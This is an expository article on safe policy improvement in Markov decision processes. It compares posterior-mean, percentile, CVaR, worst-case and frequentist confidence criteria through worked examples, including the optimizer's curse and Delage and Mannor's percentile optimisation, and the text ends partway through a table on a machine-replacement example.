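# Percentile and worst-case criteria for safe policy improvement in Markov decision processes

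## What can go wrong when a policy is improved from limited data?

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An organisation uses a fixed rule to make some decision repeatedly, such as which advertisement to show a visitor or how much of a drug to give a patient, and has kept records. An analyst wants to use those records to find a better rule, with some assurance before anyone switches to it that it will not do worse than the old one. Researchers have defined that assurance in several ways. Some ask for a level of performance that the new rule reaches with high probability, and others ask for the best result under the least favourable model that the data still allow. The assurance is needed because an analyst working from estimates can do every calculation correctly and still recommend a rule that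 does worse than its forecast and worse than the rule it replaces.

### The decision model and the records

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, introduce it with an online shop. A customer arrives, the shop shows an advertisement, and the customer adds a product to the cart, goes on browsing, or checks out. Unless the customer has left, the shop then shows another advertisement. An MDP describes this with

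- states $s$: what the shop knows about the customer at that moment (age, contents of the cart, willingness to go on shopping);
- actions $a$: the advertisements the shop could show;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the chance that the customer's state becomes $s'$ after the shop shows $a$ in state $s$;
- rewards $r$: the profit, which in this example arrives at checkout;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

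"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the customer reached that state. In drug dosing, the state would be the patient's condition, the action a dose, and the reward some measure of health.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. One customer's visit from arrival to checkout is a trajectory, and its discounted return is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. Two customers who meet the same policy will bring in different amounts, so the comparison between policies rests on the average:

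$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big].$$

This is the performance of $\pi$. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) uses the notation $\rho(\pi, P)$ when it matters which transition probabilities $P$ the average assumes. If the shop knew $P$, it could look for the best policy with well-known planning algorithms.

The shop doesn't know $P$, but it has logged data, which are trajectories recorded under earlier policies. The policy that generated a trajectory is its behaviour policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) labels each trajectory with its behaviour policy, since a log can mix several. The baseline policy is the one now in use, and a new policy must perform at least as well. The behaviour and baseline policies are often the same, but they differ if, for example,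 a clinic has three years of records under an old dosing rule and adopted its present rule last month.

All of this assumes that the process that generated the data will not change. Thomas and colleagues say that their guarantees are only approximate when it does, and that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day because of such changes.

### Small errors in the model, large errors in the value

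The obvious way to build a model from the log is to count transitions. If customers in state $s$ who saw advertisement $a$ moved to $s'$ in 30 of 100 cases, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.30. The other transition probabilities are estimated the same way, and the chosen policy is the one that performs best in the resulting model. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the observation that a policy chosen from such estimates often performs quite differently from what its designer expected.

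Part of the reason is that decisions come in sequence, so an error in a transition probability enters the calculation again at every step. Suppose a customer brings in 1 dollar of profit each month and stays for the next month with probability 0.99, and let $\gamma$ also be 0.99. The customer's value $V$ satisfies $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times V$, which gives about 50 dollars. If the probability estimated from the log is one percentage point too high, at 1.00, the computed value doubles to 100 dollars. If it is one point too low, at 0.98, the value falls by a third, to about 34 dollars. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the same errors would only change the value from 1.98 dollars to 2.00 or 1.96.

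The two wrong answers also average 67 dollars, well above 50, even though the errors in the probability cancel exactly. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, explain why. For a fixed policy the vector of values, one for each starting state, is

$$V^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} R^\pi,$$

where $P^\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy, $R^\pi$ the expected rewards, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The rewards enter linearly, so if $P^\pi$ is exact, unbiased errors in them add noise to the value without shifting it on average. The transition probabilities enter through a matrix inverse. Errors there produce noise and a systematic shift together, and both can be large when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

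In the same paper, Mannor and colleagues show the size of the problem in practice using a mail-order clothing company's records of 1.72 million customers. The records contain 164 million observations, each covering one mailing period and what the customer did in it. The model has 64 states, based on how recently and how often a customer had bought and how much they had spent, and two actions, to mail a catalogue or not. They split the data at random into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations, estimated a separate model from each, and used each model to compute the value of the company's own mailing policy. The full data gave $28.54 per customer, averaged over states, while the histogram of the 250 estimates needed an axis from $24 to $31. That is a lot of scatter for samples with around 1,400 observations per feasible transition, and it arose just from evaluating the policy that had generated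 the data, before any search for a better one.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Searching for the best policy creates another problem, which would exist even if every estimate were unbiased. Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true performance of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each policy's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10, and the analyst recommends the policy with the highest estimate.

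The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. So the winning estimate will be about

$$0.50 + 1.54 \times 0.10 \approx 0.65,$$

and the policy behind it will deliver 0.50. For the winning estimate to fall below the truth, all ten errors would have to be negative, which happens once in 1,024 times. Now suppose the baseline policy has a true performance of 0.55, and the company knows this well because it has used the policy for years. The switch then looks like a gain of 0.10 and is in fact a loss of 0.05.

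Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the phenomenon its name. The general proof is two lines long, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

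The first step holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The expression on the right is the error in the estimate of $i'$. Since $i'$ is fixed before the data are seen, this error is zero on average. The average overestimate of the chosen option is therefore at least zero.

The expected overestimate grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. For equal options with independent errors, it is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.16 with five. The example with ten options is harsh because it assumes both equal values and independent errors, so it may not carry over fully to real policies.

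Real policies differ in true value, and the further apart they are, the more often the one that looks best is the best. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three evenly spaced options in 2006. Their 2007 correction, which fixed an error in the simulation, shows that the overestimate shrinks more slowly with spacing than they first reported. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbours, the analyst picks the right option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations (the original figure was 0.22). With a gap of two, the overestimate is 0.21.

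Real estimates also share errors. An overoptimistic transition probability that raises every candidate's estimate equally gives none of them an unfair lead. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's smallest example, which has two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. When the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst then picks an option whose estimate is too high. When the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero. Policies evaluated in one estimated model share many of their errors, which reduces the overestimate. But having more candidates increases it, and the catalogue problem, with 64 states and two actions, has $2^{64}$ policies that assign one action to each state, or about 18 billion billion.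 The table for ten independent options can't be extrapolated to this problem, where the overestimate could be larger or smaller.

The problem is worse when the data are uneven. Suppose two advertisements both have a true click rate of 5%, and the behaviour policy showed one 10,000 times and the other 20 times. The estimated rate for the first will be very near 5%. The estimate for the second will be 10% or more about a quarter of the time, because two clicks are enough. Searching for the highest estimate therefore favours actions that the behaviour policy seldom took, whose estimates are the least accurate.

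Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the prior expectations are right, this removes the average disappointment. Ben-Haim reasonably asks where the prior distributions should come from. Even an estimate that is right on average can be badly wrong in a particular case. For example, a policy with a corrected estimate of 0.56 may have a true performance of 0.45, and a company with a baseline at 0.55 would want to know how likely that is.

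### Two kinds of uncertainty

A policy may do badly because of two kinds of uncertainty, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues separate with a pair of thought experiments. In the first, the same policy runs many times in a single, fully known MDP. The returns still differ from run to run, for example because customers behave unpredictably. This variation is called internal uncertainty. In the second, several MDPs are drawn from a distribution that reflects what the data leave open, and the same policy runs many times in each. The randomness of single runs averages out within each MDP, but the average returns still differ between MDPs. This variation is called parametric uncertainty, and it matters because nobody knows which of these MDPs is the real one.

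More data reduce parametric uncertainty but not internal uncertainty, while averaging over many customers does the opposite. Mannor and colleagues point out that a catalogue company with a million customers hardly cares whether a particular one buys, since good and bad luck even out across customers. But if the company's transition probabilities are wrong, they are wrong for every customer, and averaging does not help. Mannor and colleagues give the return on a single financial portfolio as a case where internal variance does matter. It matters in much the same way for a single patient.

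The criteria for safe policy improvement concern parametric uncertainty, which arises because the analyst doesn't know the true MDP. They limit how low $\rho(\pi)$ might be. Because $\rho(\pi)$ is an average over runs, a policy can satisfy any of these criteria and still give a particular customer or patient a very poor result.

The term "percentile" can be confusing because researchers have applied it to two different distributions. Filar and colleagues used it in 1995 for internal uncertainty, where the model is known and the percentile is taken over the distribution of the reward that a policy collects in it. Delage and Mannor's 2010 criterion takes the percentile over a distribution of models. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that value-at-risk, a closely related measure from finance, is also typically applied to internal uncertainty.

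### Posterior distributions and confidence bounds

A posterior distribution over models assigns probabilities to the models that remain possible given the data. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule. For transition probabilities, the update can be as simple as adding counts. Suppose the prior gives one imaginary observation to each of three outcomes (adds a product, keeps browsing, checks out), and the log has 20 real observations for some advertisement in some state, divided 3, 12 and 5. The posterior then has counts of 4, 13 and 6. Its mean probability for "adds a product" is 4/23, or 17%, but 10% and 25% remain plausible, as they would not be after 2,000 observations in the same proportions. With such counts for every state and action, the analyst can draw a complete set of transition probabilities $P$,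 compute $\rho(\pi, P)$, and repeat. If 95% of the draws give a performance of at least 0.48, then $\pi$ reaches 0.48 with posterior probability 0.95. The percentile criterion ranks policies by the performance level they reach with a chosen probability. This level depends on the prior, heavily so where there is little data.

A confidence bound needs no prior. It treats the true MDP as fixed but unknown, and the data as random. A lower bound with confidence $1-\delta$ is computed by a rule whose result exceeds the true performance with probability at most $\delta$ over the data sets that could have been drawn. In the example of the ten policies, where the error has a known standard deviation of 0.10, subtracting 0.164 from an estimate gives a bound with 95% confidence, so an estimate of 0.65 yields a bound of 0.49. This holds for a policy picked before looking at the data. If the same rule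 were applied to the best-looking of the ten, it would fail about 40% of the time. With the baseline at 0.55, a bound of 0.49 does not justify switching, and the company can keep its current policy. Behzadian and colleagues count this among the practical advantages of having a guarantee, because when it is too low, the people in charge can collect more data or try a different method. Brunskill (2019), in a set of course slides titled *Lecture 15*, states the corresponding requirement relative to the baseline, which is that with probability at least $1-\delta$, an algorithm must not replace the current policy with a worse one.

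## What do the percentile and worst-case criteria ask of a policy?

In the slides *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty*, Mannor (2007) listed four ways an analyst can respond to not knowing the true MDP: ignore the uncertainty and hope for the best, expect the worst, work with a probability distribution over models, or aim to perform well "most of the time". Each response leads to its own rule for ranking policies, and two rules can rank the same policies in opposite orders on the same data.

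A single decision is enough to show this. The known action is worth 4.8, and long use leaves no doubt about that figure. The new action leads to one of three states, worth 10, 5 and −1, and in 11 trials it led to them 4, 6 and 1 times. Taking the observed frequencies as the truth gives the new action a value of

$$\frac{4 \times 10 + 6 \times 5 + 1 \times (-1)}{11} \approx 6.27,$$

which is well above 4.8. But suppose the real probabilities were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The new action would then be worth 4.7, slightly less than the known one, and 11 trials would still show the bad state at most once about 11% of the time. So the log doesn't settle the matter.

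### Four rules based on a posterior distribution

Write $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the unknown probabilities of the three states. A uniform prior again adds one imaginary observation to each count. The posterior is then Dirichlet(5, 7, 2), where the Dirichlet is the standard distribution over sets of probabilities and its parameters are the counts. The value of the new action, $V = 10p_1 + 5p_2 - p_3$, becomes a random quantity with

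$$\mathbb{E}[V] = \frac{5 \times 10 + 7 \times 5 - 2}{14} \approx 5.93, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[V] = \frac{48.36 - 35.15}{14 + 1} \approx 0.88.$$

In the variance, 48.36 is the average squared value of the three states under the mean probabilities, and 35.15 is 5.93 squared. The standard deviation is 0.94. The percentiles below use a normal approximation for the distribution of $V$. The exact distribution has a slightly longer lower tail, so using it would lower the 5th percentile from 4.39 to about 4.3, but would not change any of the choices.

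The simplest rule is to maximise the posterior mean:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\rho(\pi, P)\big].$$

At 5.93, the new action still ranks first. This criterion averages a policy's performance across the possible models, which gives the same result as evaluating it in the average model in a one-step problem but a different result over many steps. For the customer who stays each month with probability 0.98 or 1.00, each equally likely, the average of the two values is 67 dollars, while the value in the average model is 50. The distinction matters for the optimizer's curse. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy chosen for the highest posterior mean performs, on average, exactly as well as estimated, provided that the true model is drawn from the prior. They tested this in a small problem with 5 states, 3 actions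 and 100 observations. Planning with the observed frequencies produced policies that performed much worse than estimated on average. Planning with the average model reduced this gap only a little, while maximising the average performance removed it.

The percentile criterion replaces the average with a level that the policy reaches with high posterior probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\, y} \; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_P\big(\rho(\pi, P) \ge y\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

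For the new action the level is 5.14 at $\delta = 0.20$ and 4.39 at $\delta = 0.05$. An analyst who accepts a 20% chance of falling short therefore picks the new action, and one who accepts only 5% stays with the known one. The switch comes at $\delta \approx 0.115$, the posterior probability that the new action is worth less than 4.8. (Solving this problem in a large MDP is a different matter, and a hard one.)

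In finance, the percentile is called the value at risk of $\rho(\pi, P)$. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, apply it to stocks of relief goods in a slow disaster such as a drought, where it is the smallest budget that covers the expected total cost with the chosen probability. Like the catalogue company, they can ignore internal uncertainty because costs add up over many kinds of supplies.

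Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean performance over the worst $\delta$ share of models. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik define it through a maximisation, which in the notation used here is

$$\max_\pi \; \max_b \; \Big\{\, b - \frac{1}{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(b - \rho(\pi, P),\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

The best $b$ is the percentile itself, and the term subtracted from it is the average shortfall below that level among the worst models. CVaR therefore never exceeds the percentile at the same $\delta$. For the new action, CVaR is 4.61 at $\delta = 0.20$ and 3.99 at $\delta = 0.05$. At $\delta = 0.20$, the new action ranks above the known one by its percentile of 5.14 but below it by CVaR. An analyst using CVaR would have to average over the worst 28% of models before the new action ranked higher.

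The worst-case criterion drops probabilities from the calculation and works with an ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, the set of models that the analyst wants to guard against:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \rho(\pi, P).$$

A common choice for $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all distributions within some $L_1$ distance of the posterior mean, where the $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. With a distance of 0.4, the worst model has 0.2 less probability on the state worth 10 and 0.2 more on the state worth −1. This lowers the value by $0.2 \times 11 = 2.2$ to 3.73, so the known action is better, as it is for any distance above about 0.2. If the set contains all distributions, the worst one leads to the bad state with certainty and the value is −1.

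Meraklı and Küçükyavuz find the worst-case approach appealing because it needs no probability distribution over models, but they object that it considers only a case that may hardly ever occur.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method, due to Chen and Bowling (2012), that expresses all four rules as weighted averages of the percentiles of a policy's performance. Equal weights on all percentiles give the posterior mean, and equal weights on the lowest $\delta$ share give CVaR. Putting all the weight on one percentile gives the percentile criterion, or the worst case if that percentile is the lowest. The analyst therefore chooses a rule by deciding how much each part of the distribution should count. Delage and Mannor similarly present percentile criteria as a trade-off between an optimistic and a pessimistic view.

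### How often, and how far

A percentile criterion limits how often a policy's performance falls below a level, but not how far below it falls. Suppose a clinic draws 100 models from its posterior and evaluates two dosing policies in each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Policy A scores 0.60 in 90 of the models, 0.50 in five and 0.48 in the last five. Policy B scores the same except in the last five, where it scores 0.05. Both policies score at least 0.50 in 95 models, so both have a 5th percentile of 0.50. When performance falls below that level, patients do slightly worse than promised under policy A, but the treatment almost completely fails under policy B.

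If policy B improved from 0.50 to 0.51 in the middle five models, its 5th percentile would be 0.51 and the percentile criterion would rank it above A instead of tying them, even though B would have a lower mean (0.568 against 0.589) and a much lower CVaR (0.05 against 0.48). Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik criticize the criterion for ignoring everything below the chosen level and for ignoring the mean, even among policies with equally good percentiles.

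CVaR measures the depth of the shortfall only as an average. Five bad models at 0.40 each have the same CVaR as four at 0.49 and one at 0.04. A clinic that can never accept 0.04 needs a lower limit that applies to each model, which the worst-case criterion provides for models in the ambiguity set. If the true model lies outside the set, performance can fall below that limit by any amount. In the three-state example, the probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 are 0.51 from the posterior mean, just outside the set with distance 0.4, and they make the new action worth 3.1, less than the guaranteed 3.73.

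The worst-case figure also doesn't measure how likely the true model is to lie outside the set, which depends on how the analyst built the set. Analysts usually make it large enough to hold a share $1-\delta$ of the posterior. The worst case over such a set is a valid lower bound on the $\delta$ percentile, but often a loose one. For example, the set with distance 0.4 holds about 80% of the posterior. Its worst case is 3.73, while the 20th percentile is 5.14, and the two figures lead to different actions. The bound is loose because the set leaves out models on all sides of the posterior mean, including many in which the new action does very well. The posterior probability that the new action is worth at least 3.73 is about 99%, so the bound is more conservative than 80% confidence requires.

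*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, with a Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) posterior and rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The worst case over a set that holds 80% of the posterior is 0.025. The paper reports 0.17 for the 20th percentile, but an exact calculation gives 0.15, which is still six times the worst-case figure.

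### Why δ cannot go to zero

Setting $\delta = 0$ in the percentile criterion allows no chance of failure. Behzadian and colleagues note that this maximises the worst-case return, just as $\delta = 0.5$ maximises the median. Under a Dirichlet prior, the worst case covers every possible set of transition probabilities, because the posterior can make some sets very unlikely but never rules any out, however much data arrive. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the criterion "useless" in this case.

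In the example, ten times the data in the same proportions raises the 5th percentile of the new action from 4.39 to 5.72, and the analyst switches to it. At $\delta = 0$, the action's value is −1 whether there are 11 observations, 110, or 11 million. Every other action that could conceivably lead to the bad state also gets the value −1, so the criterion gives no basis for choosing among them.

The problem comes from the shape of the posterior. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz assume a finite list of possible models, so the limit of complete confidence makes sense because it is the worst case over that list. The guarantee then depends on which models are listed. With a Dirichlet posterior, the analyst also has to exclude some models, either by accepting a positive $\delta$ or by deciding which models are too implausible to guard against.

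### Random models or random data

So far the data have been fixed and the model random. The frequentist form of the requirement reverses this. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy with performance below $\rho_-$ is at most $\delta$, where the user chooses both numbers. Writing $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the policy that the algorithm returns from the data set $D$, the requirement is

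$$\Pr_D\big(\rho(\mathcal{A}(D)) < \rho_-\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for every possible true MDP}.$$

The algorithm may also answer "no solution found", which never counts as a failure.

An algorithm that never proposes a new policy satisfies the formula. The limit $\delta$ applies to all data sets, including those from which the algorithm proposes nothing. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and an algorithm proposes a new policy from only 10 data sets in 100, up to half of its proposed policies could perform below $\rho_-$ without breaking the guarantee.

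In the example, a one-sided t-test, which assumes that the average of the 11 observations is roughly normal, gives a 95% lower confidence bound of $6.27 - 1.81 \times 1.04 \approx 4.39$. This happens to equal the 5th percentile of the posterior, but the two numbers mean different things. The percentile means that, given these 11 observations and the uniform prior, the new action is worth at least 4.39 with probability 95%. The t-test bound means that if we drew many logs from the true probabilities and computed a bound from each, about 95% of the bounds would be below the true value. The test doesn't show whether this log is one of the other 5%. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the Bayesian interval as fixed bounds around a random quantity, whereas in a confidence interval the bounds are random and the quantity is fixed.

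Each reading has its price. The Bayesian one depends on the prior. Averaged over true models that come from the prior, the percentile fails at most a share $\delta$ of the time, but for one particular MDP that the prior treats as unlikely it can fail far more often. The frequentist guarantee has to hold for every MDP, including the least favourable, and this makes it more cautious. Eleven observations are too few to trust the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the fact that each outcome lies between −1 and 10, gives a valid bound without it:

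$$6.27 - 11 \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 11}} \approx 2.21.$$

Searching among policies also affects the two readings differently. Picking the best-looking of ten policies raised the failure rate of a 5% confidence bound to about 40%. A posterior probability needs no correction for the search, because it already depends on all the data and the search adds no information about the model. If the prior is right, the statement "this policy reaches 4.39 with probability 95%" is as true of a policy chosen from thousands as of one picked in advance.

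The worst-case criterion can be compatible with either reading, depending on how the ambiguity set is built. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) takes the worst case over a confidence region, which the analyst derives from an observed history so that it contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. Behzadian and colleagues instead build a set that contains at least $1-\delta$ of the probability in a posterior distribution.

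### Absolute and relative bounds

In the example, the value of the known action was certain, so "worth at least 4.8" and "at least as good as the present choice" were the same requirement. Usually the baseline policy's performance is uncertain too, and the two requirements differ. An absolute bound requires the new policy's performance to reach a fixed number, $\rho(\pi, P) \ge \rho_-$, while a relative bound requires it to be at least that of the baseline policy $\pi_b$ in the same model, $\rho(\pi, P) \ge \rho(\pi_b, P)$.

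Suppose a shop considers two models equally likely. In one, customers are reluctant to buy, and the baseline policy achieves 0.30 and the new policy 0.40. In the other, customers buy readily, and the baseline achieves 0.70 and the new policy 0.80. The new policy is better by 0.10 in both models, so it meets the relative requirement with certainty. If the shop instead sets $\rho_-$ to 0.50, the baseline's average, the new policy falls below it with probability one half, and the shop rejects the policy even though it carries no risk of doing worse than the baseline. If the shop sets $\rho_-$ to 0.40, it accepts a policy that achieves 0.45 in both models, even though that policy would do much worse than the baseline if customers buy readily.

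A relative bound takes advantage of uncertainty that the two policies share, but it requires evaluating both policies in every model. An absolute bound suits a user who has a fixed requirement, such as a minimum cure rate or a budget, or who knows the baseline's performance well from long use. Algorithms that guarantee relative improvement usually allow the new policy to perform slightly worse than the baseline.

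The table lists the value of the new action under each rule. The analyst chooses it when that value is above 4.8.

| Rule | What is random | Value of the new action | Choice | Limit on performance below the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | nothing | 6.27 | new | none |
| Posterior mean | the model | 5.93 | new | none |
| Percentile, δ = 0.20 | the model | 5.14 | new | in at most 20% of models, by any amount |
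| Percentile, δ = 0.05 | the model | 4.39 | known | in at most 5% of models, by any amount |
| CVaR, δ = 0.20 | the model | 4.61 | known | the worst 20% of models average 4.61 |
| CVaR, δ = 0.05 | the model | 3.99 | known | the worst 5% of models average 3.99 |
| Worst case, $L_1$ distance up to 0.4 | nothing | 3.73 | known | never inside the set, no limit outside |
| Worst case, all distributions | nothing | −1 | known | never |
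| Confidence bound by t-test, δ = 0.05 | the data | 4.39 | known | for about 5% of data sets, by any amount |
| Confidence bound by Hoeffding, δ = 0.05 | the data | 2.21 | known | for at most 5% of data sets, by any amount |

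## How did Delage and Mannor optimise a percentile, and what did they prove?

Finding the percentile for a single new action took one line of arithmetic, but in an MDP every policy has its own distribution of performance over the plausible models, and the analyst wants the policy with the highest percentile. In *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), Delage and Mannor presented this criterion and workable methods for it. They also proposed a strategy for gathering data when the analyst can use money, time or computation to reduce the uncertainty. Their longer article appeared in 2010, but Delage lists it as a finalist for a 2007 award, so the two papers date from about the same time. In it, they treat uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions separately, and find some forms of the problem efficiently solvable and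 others "highly intractable".

### Why the general problem is hard

Delage and Mannor proved that optimising the percentile is NP-hard when the uncertainty about the parameters can take any form. Mannor adds in his slides that it stays NP-hard even if the analyst knows the transition probabilities and only the rewards are uncertain. A method that solved every case of an NP-hard problem quickly would also give a quick way to solve a large class of famous problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

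A toy problem illustrates the difficulty. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and three equally likely models. A is worth 8 and B is worth 0 in the first model, A is worth 0 and B is worth 8 in the second, and A is worth 6 and B is worth 5 in the third. With $\delta = 1/3$, a policy has to reach its level in two of the three models, so the level is its second-lowest value. Always choosing B gives a level of 5. As the policy chooses A more often, the level rises to 5.33 when A is chosen a third of the time, falls to 4 at an even split, and then climbs to 6 when A is always chosen. An analyst who starts from B and makes only small improvements will stop at 5.33 and never reach the better policy of always choosing A.

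There are two peaks because the policy is allowed to fail in one model, and each peak corresponds to ignoring a different model. If the analyst knew in advance which models to ignore, the remaining problem would be easy to solve. With known transitions, it would be a linear program, a standard problem that solvers handle at very large sizes. But with 100 models and $\delta = 0.05$, there are about 75 million ways to choose which five to ignore.

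Meraklı and Küçükyavuz point out that when transitions are uncertain and there is a list of possible models, even maximising average performance is NP-hard, because one policy has to serve in all of them. If the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, the analyst can maximise the average by replacing each uncertain reward with its mean and solving an ordinary MDP.

Exact methods therefore rely on search. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give each model in a finite list a yes-or-no variable that records whether the policy meets its performance level in that model, then pass the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, report that mixed-integer programming had so far solved only small MDPs.

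### Gaussian rewards and known transitions

The problem becomes much easier if the uncertain rewards follow a joint normal distribution and the transition probabilities are known. The key is to describe a policy by how often it does things. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$x(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\, a_t = a\}\Big].$$

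The performance of the policy is then the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward, or $\rho = x \cdot r$. This is linear in $x$. With known transitions, the possible frequencies are the nonnegative vectors that satisfy

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = q(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s',$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the starting state. The equation just balances the books, since every visit to $s'$ is either a start there or an arrival from somewhere else. To turn an $x$ back into a policy, the analyst divides each $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state, which gives the probability of $a$ in $s$.

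Now let the rewards have mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is normal, so $x \cdot r$ has mean $x \cdot \mu$ and standard deviation $\|\Sigma^{1/2} x\|$. Its $\delta$ percentile lies $z$ standard deviations below the mean, where $z$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$ (1.645 for $\delta = 0.05$). The whole problem is therefore

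$$\max_{x \ge 0} \;\; x \cdot \mu - z\, \|\Sigma^{1/2} x\|$$

subject to the balance equations. For $\delta$ up to 0.5, $z$ is at least zero, and subtracting a multiple of a norm from a linear function leaves a function with a single peak and no dips. Problems of this form are second-order cone programs, and efficient solvers exist for them. Above $\delta = 0.5$ the sign of $z$ flips and the analyst would be adding the norm instead, which destroys this property. As Mannor notes, without the norm term the program is the ordinary one that ignores uncertainty, so the only thing added is a charge for spread.

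The normal distribution has some justification here, because a normal prior for each mean reward, combined with observations that have normal noise of known variance, gives a normal posterior.

Take a one-step example with $\delta = 0.05$. The posterior for option A has mean 10 and standard deviation 3, the one for option B has mean 9 and standard deviation 1, and the two are independent. Choosing A alone guarantees $10 - 1.645 \times 3 \approx 5.07$, and B alone guarantees 7.36. But a policy that chooses A a share $w$ of the time has the level

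$$9 + w - 1.645\sqrt{9w^2 + (1-w)^2},$$

which is highest at $w \approx 0.16$, where it is 7.57. Randomising raises the guarantee for two reasons. The mean goes up by 0.16, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.97, because an error in the estimate for A is unlikely to coincide with an equal error in the estimate for B.

Mixing A and B reduces risk in the same way as diversifying a portfolio. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Mixing helps here because the uncertainty is about averages. A company that applies the policy to a million customers gets 16% of A's average and 84% of B's, whereas a single patient gets one drug or the other. The gain also depends on the errors in the two estimates being independent. If the estimates always erred in the same direction and in proportion, the mixture would have standard deviation $1 + 2w$, and the best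 choice would be B alone.

When the allowed risk $\delta$ is above about 0.37, the analyst should use A all the time. As $\delta$ shrinks towards zero, the share of A falls towards 10%, where the standard deviation is lowest.

If the analyst has overestimated a reward, the same error recurs at every visit, so repeating the decision doesn't average it out. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same choice at every step, the frequencies add up to 10, so the mean and the standard deviation are both ten times as large, and the guarantee for B alone becomes 73.6.

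The same formula gives the value of information, the subject of the 2007 paper's exploration strategy. If a trial reduced A's standard deviation from 3 to 1 and left its mean at 10, the best mixture would choose A about 74% of the time and guarantee 8.45 instead of 7.57. The trial would also move A's mean unpredictably, which makes it worth more on average because the analyst can shift towards B if A does worse than expected and towards A if it does better. The trial is therefore worth at least 0.88, which the analyst can compare with its cost if that can be expressed on the same scale. Data about an action that no sensible mixture would use are not worth collecting, because they would not raise the guarantee.

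### The machine replacement problem

In his slides, Mannor tested the cone program on a machine with 50 states, whose owner can let it run or repair it. All the costs are uncertain and normally distributed. Letting the machine run mostly costs around zero, with a variance of 0.01. Most of the large costs have mean 130 and variance 1, but one has mean 130 and variance 20, and one has mean 100 and variance 800. The last has the lowest mean of the large costs and is by far the least certain. Mannor compared a nominal policy, which ignores the uncertainty, with a robust policy and a chance-constrained policy, which optimises a percentile. He drew a histogram of the discounted cost of each policy, with a 99% interval.

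The histograms have no accompanying table of figures, but the costs alone show how three such policies can differ. Suppose, as a simplification, that the owner has three options, one step apart, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. The table gives each option's discounted cost at its mean, at its 99th percentile, and at five standard deviations above its mean.

| Option | Average | 99% level | Five standard deviations up |
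|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now (mean 130, variance 1) | 130 | 132 | 135 |
| Repair one step later (mean 130, variance 20) | 117 | 126 | 137 |
| Pay the uncertain cost two steps later (mean 100, variance 800) | 81 | 134 | 196 |

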